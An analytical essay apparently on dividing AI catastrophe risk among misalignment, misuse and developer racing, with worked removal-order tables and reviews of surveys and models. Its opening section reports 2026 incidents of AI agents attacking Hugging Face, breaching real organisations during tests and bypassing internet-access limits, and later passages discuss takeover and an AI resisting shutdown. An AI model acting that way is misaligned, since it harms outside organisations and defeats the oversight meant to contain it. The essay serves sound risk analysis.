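Anthropic's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence of how developers behave under competition. In February, the company, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

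This condition resembles the result of the two-team race, in which the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. The condition is good evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise, but weaker evidence about risk, because a company can drop a pledge without training any model that the pledge would have blocked.

Events later in the year suggest that incidents can also slow a race. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had since paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August.

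Three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

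OpenAI paused again in September, this time covering all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026), but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). In both accounts, the company slowed down after its systems did things it had not intended.

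If racing makes such incidents more common and incidents then slow racing, the two form a feedback loop like that between obesity and sleep apnoea. Removing misalignment first would also remove the incidents, so developers might race harder. The extra racing could no longer cause harm through misalignment, but it could still lead to misuse or war.

The evidence for this loop is thin because it comes from two companies over two months, and both also had customers, regulators and reputations to think about. The first pause did not take OpenAI out of the competition for long. The company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting the large training run. None of these events shows how much the probability of a catastrophe changed.

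### Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

Racing probably makes both misalignment and misuse worse, but reducing misalignment might increase misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that ignores instructions. Alignment techniques make AI systems more predictable and useful, including to malicious people.

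They support this by looking at how particular techniques work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers usually want answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty also makes a model a better source of dangerous information. Training for harmlessness is supposed to stop the model from providing that information, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and anyone able to train the model further can cheaply undo it.

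A related method, constitutional AI, replaces most of the human feedback with feedback from another model. Its inventors acknowledged in 2022 that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Another technique, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity and can, for example, make the model less honest as easily as more honest.

Anyone who can use a model can try to talk it out of its restrictions, but retraining it requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings. Developers have all of this access, and so does everyone else if a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore worry about developers as well as users, including developers acting under orders from a dictator.

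Most of this is inferred from how the techniques work, and there is little direct evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Neither study found a significant difference in how workable the plans were, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to developers' reports from 2025 as signs that models were becoming more useful for such tasks. Even a large difference would not have settled the matter, because the studies compare people with and without a model, while testing the supposed tradeoff would require comparing a well-aligned model with a badly aligned one.

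Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow for several exceptions. Robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, could make misuse harder without giving anyone finer control over the model. A capable AI that firmly holds the goal of resisting misuse could do the same. But many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, and people can also redirect such a system towards harm.

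Another exception is an AI that serves the goals of everyone whose interests matter, because it would have nobody to harm on its operators' behalf. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that aligned AGI is dangerous by definition because it does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject that definition, since AGI could be aligned with a broader group, but they think the danger remains in practice because people could retrain the system to serve narrower goals.

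Partial alignment can have better or worse results than the simple tradeoff suggests. It might be good enough to prevent an AI takeover but not to support a long campaign of misuse. Or it might do little to prevent a takeover but still let someone use a very powerful system for a single devastating attack.

A critic could also challenge the tradeoff by denying that misaligned AI is likely to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that, for most goals, extreme power is no more useful than a moderate amount. They reply that extreme power would be useful for goals with no natural limit, and that a sufficiently superior AI could acquire it easily. They call the takeover argument credible but not established. If Sharadin is right, alignment prevents less harm than its supporters think, but it could still make misuse easier.

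Whether removing misalignment first raises or lowers its share depends on what kind of aligned AI replaces the misaligned kind. If the replacement obeys whoever controls it, removing misalignment first leaves more misuse to remove afterwards. Misalignment's share could even be negative, as in the earlier example where removing A made B more harmful. If the replacement reliably refuses to help with attacks, removing misalignment also removes some misuse, so misalignment gets a larger share when it is removed first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not claim that alignment raises the total risk, and they say it may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse.

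*Against racing to AGI* suggests that the risks of misalignment and misuse may be "anti-correlated", because learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. This is a claim about how people should revise their beliefs, and it does not show that preventing one risk increases the other. A doctor who rules out one cause of a fever should think the other causes more likely, but ruling one out does not make the others more common. Risk shares depend on the effect of removing misalignment, not the effect of learning that it was never a problem.

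Misuse could also lead to misalignment. Grey and Segerie mention that malicious people might corrupt a system's training. If the result is an AI with goals that nobody wanted, not even the saboteurs, the harm depends on both misuse and misalignment. If a thief instead retrains a stolen model to cause destruction, the model does what the thief intends. That harm is entirely misuse, and better alignment techniques may have made the misuse easier.

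### What experts thought was most likely

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was an early attempt to compare the causes of AI catastrophe. In August 2020, Clarke and his colleagues asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios for an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) they found most likely, and 75 replied.

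The answers can be read as risk shares only if each catastrophe fits just one scenario. Schuett acknowledged limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios", and the team advised readers to treat the results with caution. Suppose a company rushes out a poorly tested system, criminals use it to disable a power grid, and the system then resists attempts to shut it down. A respondent could reasonably classify this as racing, misuse or misalignment, so two respondents who expected the same future could give different answers.

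A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also objected that one question seemed to combine the dangers of using AI too much and too little. The team replied that it should have explained this in the instructions, but defended combining them because different decisions about AI could have avoided the catastrophe in both cases. This is a removal test, which several causes can pass at once. In the power grid example, better testing, tighter security against criminals or a system that accepted shutdown might each have prevented the catastrophe. Even a perfect forecast of how often people would label a catastrophe "misuse" would not show how many catastrophes would be avoided without misuse.

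The survey also predates the wide public use of language models, so it does not show how the incidents of 2026 might have changed specialists' opinions.

### An attribution for AI-assisted cyber attacks

A study of cyber attacks comes closer to the calculations used for smoking and stroke. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware, disruption of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable attackers. They estimated the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

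They first estimated these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could complete certain tasks from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They considered an AI as good as the best systems of late 2025, and a hypothetical one that could complete all the tasks.

Murray and colleagues had human experts estimate the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

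The effect of AI was divided among the four factors using Shapley values calculated on a log scale. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of the number by which AI multiplies that factor, whatever order the factors are considered in.

An invented example shows what these shares do and do not measure. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed and makes each success 1.2 times as damaging, but doesn't change how many attempts each attacker makes. Yearly damage is then 3.6 times as high as without AI. Removing a factor means returning it to its level without AI, and the last two columns give the proportion of the extra damage that this would prevent.

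| Factor | Share of the log increase | Extra damage prevented if removed first | Extra damage prevented if removed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 54% | 69% | 38% |
| Chance of success | 32% | 46% | 19% |
| Damage per success | 14% | 23% | 8% |
| Attempts per attacker | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The log shares rank the factors correctly, but a government that kept the number of attackers from doubling would prevent between 38% and 69% of the extra damage, depending on what other measures had already been taken.

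In the study, no factor was the main driver in every scenario. A factor that mattered greatly in one scenario could be unimportant in another or reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. With the AI of late 2025, total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

Some of the negative contributions are probably artefacts. The simulated experts sometimes said that AI would make little difference to highly skilled attackers, or would slightly hinder them. But they gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which often included a small chance of very high values. Removing those high values lowers the average, so the modelled risk can fall even though none of the experts gave a strong reason to expect it. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell.

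Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's percentage by dividing its contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions. If AI doubled the number of attackers but lowered their chance of success by a fifth, the two factors would get 76% and −24%, which add up to 52%. The published percentages therefore show how much each factor changed relative to the others, but they may not add up to 100% when some contributions are negative.

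In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of human experts' estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

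The study divides the extra risk from AI among the parts of a cyber attack, and every scenario is a case of misuse. So even if the numbers were precise, they would not be shares of misalignment, misuse and racing. The study cannot show whether better-aligned models would help the attackers more, or how many attacks would be avoided if developers competed less. It also measures economic damage, which may not have the same causes as a catastrophe.

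### Pathways without a common equation

Researchers who study all the hazards together have been more reluctant to give numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces how six risks, including cyber attacks, sudden loss of control and geopolitical conflict, could develop step by step from hazard to harm. Chin intends the pathways as a way to find points for intervention, not as a quantitative model.

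Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, go a little further by writing down what each pathway might depend on. Their score for autonomous misalignment depends on an AI's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic skill, as well as how misaligned it is and how weak the safeguards are. Misuse has a shorter list, because a person can do harm with an AI that does little on its own. They add a pathway for failures within organisations and another for competition, and combine the four as

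catastrophic risk = Φ(misalignment, misuse, organisational failure, competition)

They leave Φ unspecified, so it stands for whatever the true relationship is. They say that the pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor assumed to be independent. For example, competition may weaken safeguards, and weak safeguards appear in the lists for all four pathways. If ending a race strengthened the safeguards, every score could fall, not just the one for competition.

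Sienicki and Sienicki also explain that they do not multiply all the factors together because the risk would then be zero whenever any factor was zero, as if every catastrophe needed all of them, the way phenylketonuria needs both the gene and the diet. Adding the three hazards together would assume that they do not affect one another. Calculating shares without either assumption would require estimates of eight risks: one for the world as it is, and one for each of the seven ways of removing one, two or all three hazards.

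## AI hazard shares calculated under all six orders

The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the shares of three AI hazards change with the removal order. They are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

Suppose that a catastrophe can happen through misalignment or through misuse, and that neither affects the other. Racing between developers does no harm by itself but makes both more likely. A catastrophe here, following Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. With racing, the chance of a catastrophe over some fixed period is 10% through misalignment and 5% through misuse. Without racing, the chances are 4% and 3%.

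### What removing each hazard means

As in the health studies, removing a hazard means assuming it never existed. Removing misalignment means every AI system capable of causing a catastrophe pursues only goals that its developers or users intended. The 10% falls to zero, and the chance of misuse stays the same. Removing misuse means nobody tries to cause a catastrophe with AI, or every attempt fails. Removing racing means developers build the same systems under a binding agreement, and none of them cuts safety effort to stay ahead.

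The definition of removing racing matters most. If it meant that nobody built advanced AI, the other two hazards would disappear too, and racing would account for 100% of the risk whenever it was removed first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, describes a less drastic change, in which the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, still sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under such a plan, so on his view a world without racing would be far from safe.

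The example also leaves out some dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a breakdown of society after repeated disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what they are told. They point out that solving alignment eliminates only the first. The example covers the first two, and a later version adds war. If the last two together carried a separate 3% risk that removing the other three didn't affect, the total risk would be 17.1%, and the three hazards' shares would add up to 82.4% instead of 100%.

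Real catastrophes may not fit cleanly into either misalignment or misuse. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may involve autonomous systems. A catastrophe that needed both hazards would be attributed to whichever was removed first, so the shares would depend on the order in another way, which this example leaves out.

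### The eight risks and the six orders

With all three hazards present, the chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the total risk is 14.5%. The same calculation gives the risk after any set of hazards is removed.

| Hazards removed | Risk through misalignment | Risk through misuse | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Racing | 4% | 3% | 6.88% |
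| Misalignment | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Misuse | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Racing and misalignment | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Racing and misuse | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing racing first lowers the risk from 14.5% to 6.88%, a drop of 7.62 percentage points, so racing's share is 52.6% of the original risk. Removing misalignment next lowers the risk to 3%, which gives misalignment a share of 26.8%. Removing misuse last eliminates the remaining risk, which gives misuse a share of 20.7%. The shares for the other five orders are calculated in the same way.

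| Removal order | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, misalignment, misuse | 52.6% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Racing, misuse, misalignment | 52.6% | 27.6% | 19.9% |
| Misalignment, racing, misuse | 13.8% | 65.5% | 20.7% |
| Misalignment, misuse, racing | 0% | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| Misuse, racing, misalignment | 41.4% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Misuse, misalignment, racing | 0% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
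| Average | 26.7% | 47.0% | 26.3% |

Racing has the largest share in three orders and misalignment in the other three. Misuse's share varies least, from 19.9% to 34.5%. Some rows add up to 100.1% because of rounding.

### Why racing gets nothing when it goes last

Racing adds six points to the risk of misalignment and two points to the risk of misuse. The catastrophes behind those extra points each need two causes, like the lung cancers that needed both smoking and asbestos, so the sequential method attributes them to whichever of the two causes is removed first.

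If misalignment is removed before racing, the six points count towards misalignment, and racing's share is at most the two points it adds to misuse, or 13.8% of the original risk. If only misuse is removed before racing, racing's share is the six points, or 41.4%. If both are removed first, racing's share is zero because it has nothing left to amplify.

Racing is harmful despite its share of zero, since ending the race while the other hazards remain would cut the total risk by more than half.

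The order also matters slightly because there is a 0.5% chance that misalignment and misuse would each have caused a catastrophe. Misalignment's share is therefore 65.5% if it is removed first and 69.0% if it is removed after misuse but before racing. A logarithmic scale of survival would eliminate this small difference, but racing's share would still be 54.5% if it is removed first and zero if it is removed last.

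### Upstream-first and tractable-first orders

Mason and Tu's rule of starting upstream puts racing first, because racing makes the other two hazards more likely. Racing's share is then 52.6%. The rule doesn't determine whether misalignment or misuse comes next, but in this example that choice changes their shares by less than one percentage point.

If at each step we remove the cause whose removal lowers the risk most, misalignment goes first because it has the largest individual attributable fraction, 65.5%. Removing misuse second brings the risk to zero. Racing then gets no share, although its own attributable fraction is above 50%.

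Removing the easiest hazard first could produce any of the six orders, because people disagree about which hazard is easiest to remove. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment soon would start with misalignment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the difficulty of alignment "open and hotly-disputed" and think no evidence can settle it until sufficiently capable systems exist.

Misuse doesn't look easy to prevent either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that no AI company has managed to prevent misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts. They also argue that social measures have more influence on misuse than on a sudden takeover, since a powerful enough hostile system would overcome any institutions people had built. Monitoring suspicious customers, for example, might stop an attacker but would do little against an AI that had already escaped control.

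There are reasons to think racing is tractable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect measures against racing to reduce both misalignment and misuse, whereas technical alignment work may reduce one and increase the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to cooperation between rivals during the Cold War, though they do not estimate how likely such cooperation is on AI. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, so countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement. However, *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

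Two people could therefore accept every number in the table of eight risks and still report very different shares. Someone who expects a treaty before a solution to alignment would attribute 52.6% of the risk to racing, while someone who expects technical solutions to both misalignment and misuse before any treaty would attribute none.

### A published calculation for the causes of racing

Gan (2026) makes the closest published calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan asks why companies race and removes two causes in both orders, but does not divide risk among misalignment, misuse and racing.

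The model has three AI companies and covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, which increases the danger. Gan takes the main inputs from another group's scenario, where, if the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan describes these inputs as illustrative, not as estimates.

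If the companies set one pace for all of them to maximise their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Two forces make them go faster:

- **The contest.** A company that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize.
- **The hazard externality.** Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two companies bear the rest.

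A company slows down as long as another month of delay reduces the danger by more than a minimum amount. That minimum varies with the forces present. Gan measures the reduction in percentage points of cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe.

1. With neither force, delay costs the companies only the wait for future profits, and the minimum is 0.25 a month.
2. The contest alone makes a month's head start worth a further 2.5, which raises the minimum to 2.75.
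3. The externality alone triples the original minimum to 0.75, because a company that counts a third of the danger needs three times the reduction to make a delay worthwhile.
4. With both forces, the minimum is 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3.

The two forces multiply each other, so the one that goes first gets most of the credit.

| Forces present | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 75% |
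| Contest only | 33% |
| Externality only | 12% |
| Neither | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. Removing it after the externality closes 39%, and the average is 65%. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe during the race. The contest's share is then 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, averaging 44%, so the externality is now the larger cause on average.

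These percentages are weak evidence about real companies. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model companies would spend half their computing power on research, and the percentages change with the prize and the assumed danger. The calculation is better evidence that order matters in a model that includes an explanation of how racing creates danger, unlike the example above, where the probabilities were chosen directly.

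In Gan's figures, racing's share also depends heavily on what "removing racing" means. Gan interprets the catastrophe as misalignment and leaves out misuse, so racing and misalignment can be treated as two factors. The joint pace lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, which gives racing a share of about 92% if it is removed first. But that pace requires the companies to use only 0.06% of their computing power to make AI more capable, which is close to stopping. If the companies may delay by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%, and racing's share is 37%. If a single company slows to the joint pace and the others respond, the risk is 57% and racing's share is 24%. In all three cases, racing's share would be zero if misalignment were removed first.

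### If alignment makes misuse easier

In the first version of the example, removing misalignment did not affect misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's distinction between static and dynamic alignment gives a reason to doubt this. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals and may stop serving them once they change their minds, while a dynamically aligned system follows their goals as those goals change, which makes it easier to misuse.

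Suppose removing misalignment raises the risk of misuse from 5% to 8% with racing, and from 3% to 5% without racing. All other inputs stay the same. Removing misalignment first now lowers the total risk from 14.5% to 8%, rather than to 5%.

| Removal order | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, misalignment, misuse | 52.6% | 13.0% | 34.5% |
| Racing, misuse, misalignment | 52.6% | 27.6% | 19.9% |
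| Misalignment, racing, misuse | 20.7% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Misalignment, misuse, racing | 0% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Misuse, racing, misalignment | 41.4% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Misuse, misalignment, racing | 0% | 69.0% | 31.0% |

Misalignment's share in the second row is the same as before, because misuse has already gone and cannot rise.

With racing still removed last, swapping the order of misalignment and misuse now reverses their ranking. Removing misalignment first gives misuse 55.2% and misalignment 44.8%, while removing misuse first gives misalignment 69.0% and misuse 31.0%. When misalignment is removed first and racing last, misuse has the larger share if removing misalignment would raise the risk of misuse above 7.25%, half the original total. If that risk rose above the full 14.5%, misalignment's share would be negative.

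Misalignment now affects misuse, so this version also changes the order under the upstream rule to racing, misalignment, then misuse. Misalignment's share in this order is 13.0%, its smallest in any order, because the extra misuse that alignment makes possible is subtracted from it.

### If the risks are high

Published probabilities vary widely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% to 75%, depending on how much effort and political will go into preventing it.

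Suppose that misalignment has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe with racing and 40% without, and that misuse has a 30% chance with racing and 20% without. The total risk is 72%. Misalignment's share ranges from 44.4%, when it is removed after racing but before misuse, to 83.3%, when it is removed after misuse but before racing. It has the largest share in every order.

The order of misalignment and misuse matters much more when risk is high, because there is now an 18% chance that both would have caused a catastrophe. When racing is removed last, misalignment's share is 58.3% if it is removed before misuse and 83.3% if it is removed after, a difference of 25 percentage points. In the original example, the difference was 3.4 points.

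Racing no longer ranks first because these inputs make it a weaker amplifier, not because the risk is high. It now multiplies both hazards by 1.5, whereas in the original example it multiplied misalignment by 2.5 and misuse by about 1.7. If racing kept its original strength at the higher level of risk, the chances of misalignment and misuse without racing would be 24% and 18%. Racing would then get 47.7% if it were removed first, and would again have the largest share.

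### If racing can cause a catastrophe by itself

Grey and Segerie treat racing as an amplifier, but Chin lists a classification that makes the AI race a separate category alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AI. One reason to treat it separately is that there could be a preventive war over AI.

Suppose racing has its own 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the other two causes, and the remaining inputs are as in the original example. The total risk rises to 16.21%. If racing is removed last, a 2% risk remains until that step, so racing's share is 2/16.21, or 12.3%. Its share rises to 57.6% if it is removed first.

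Even this small separate route raises racing's average share from 26.7% to 35.3%. The 2% chance of war might also depend on the other hazards. A country may have more reason to attack a rival that is about to control a reliable AI than one whose AI ignores instructions. If removing misalignment raised the chance of war from 2% to 4%, racing's share would be 24.7% when racing is removed last.

### If each removal is only half effective

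Complete removal is unrealistic for all three hazards. Suppose instead that measures against misalignment and misuse halve those hazards' probabilities, and that a measure against racing halves the increase that racing causes. With only the racing measure in place, misalignment would have a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse 4%.

Together, the three measures lower the total risk from 14.5% to 5.43%, a reduction of 9.07 percentage points. The table gives each measure's share of that reduction.

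| Order of measures | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, misalignment, misuse | 41.7% | 37.0% | 21.3% |
| Racing, misuse, misalignment | 41.7% | 37.8% | 20.5% |
| Misalignment, racing, misuse | 26.4% | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Misalignment, misuse, racing | 21.4% | 52.4% | 26.2% |
| Misuse, racing, misalignment | 37.4% | 37.8% | 24.8% |
| Misuse, misalignment, racing | 21.4% | 53.7% | 24.8% |

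Racing's share is no longer zero when it comes last, because half of the misalignment and misuse remains for it to amplify. The order matters less than with complete removal, but it still determines whether racing or misalignment has the largest share.

This version assumes that developers do not respond to the measures, but they might, as they do in Gan's model. There, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66%. Gan expects the same response to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If developers do react this way, a partial success against misalignment would increase racing, and misalignment's share when it is removed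 first would be smaller than the table shows.

### Which findings depend on the inputs

The ranges below cover all six orders, with the averages in brackets. The last row gives shares of the risk removed.

| Version | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse | Largest share in at least one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0–52.6% (26.7%) | 26.8–69.0% (47.0%) | 19.9–34.5% (26.3%) | Racing, misalignment |
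| Alignment makes misuse easier | 0–52.6% (27.9%) | 13.0–69.0% (37.8%) | 19.9–55.2% (34.3%) | All three |
| High risk | 0–27.8% (16.2%) | 44.4–83.3% (59.3%) | 16.7–41.7% (24.5%) | Misalignment |
| Racing has its own route | 12.3–57.6% (35.3%) | 23.9–60.5% (41.4%) | 17.8–30.2% (23.2%) | Racing, misalignment |
| Half-effective removal | 21.4–41.7% (31.7%) | 37.0–53.7% (45.2%) | 20.5–26.2% (23.1%) | Racing, misalignment |

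In every version, racing has its smallest share when it is removed last. Misalignment always has its smallest share when it is removed after racing but before misuse, and its largest when it is removed after misuse but before racing. Removing racing first lowers misalignment's share because it also removes the part of misalignment that racing caused, while removing misuse first raises it because preventing misalignment then saves people whom misuse would otherwise have harmed.

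Racing also has its largest share when it is removed first in all five versions, but this would not hold for every set of inputs. In the high-risk version, racing's share is the same 27.8% if it is removed second, after misuse. Suppose racing raised the chance of misalignment from 50% to 80% and the chance of misuse from 40% to 50%. Removing racing would then lower the total risk by 20 points if it were removed first and by 30 points if it were removed after misuse.

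Racing can get a zero share only if it cannot cause the outcome on its own and the other hazards are removed completely. Whether it can rank first depends mainly on how strongly it amplifies those hazards. Misalignment has the highest average share in all five versions because the inputs make it twice as likely as misuse while developers race. Swapping the two hazards' probabilities in the original example would give misuse the 47.0% average instead.
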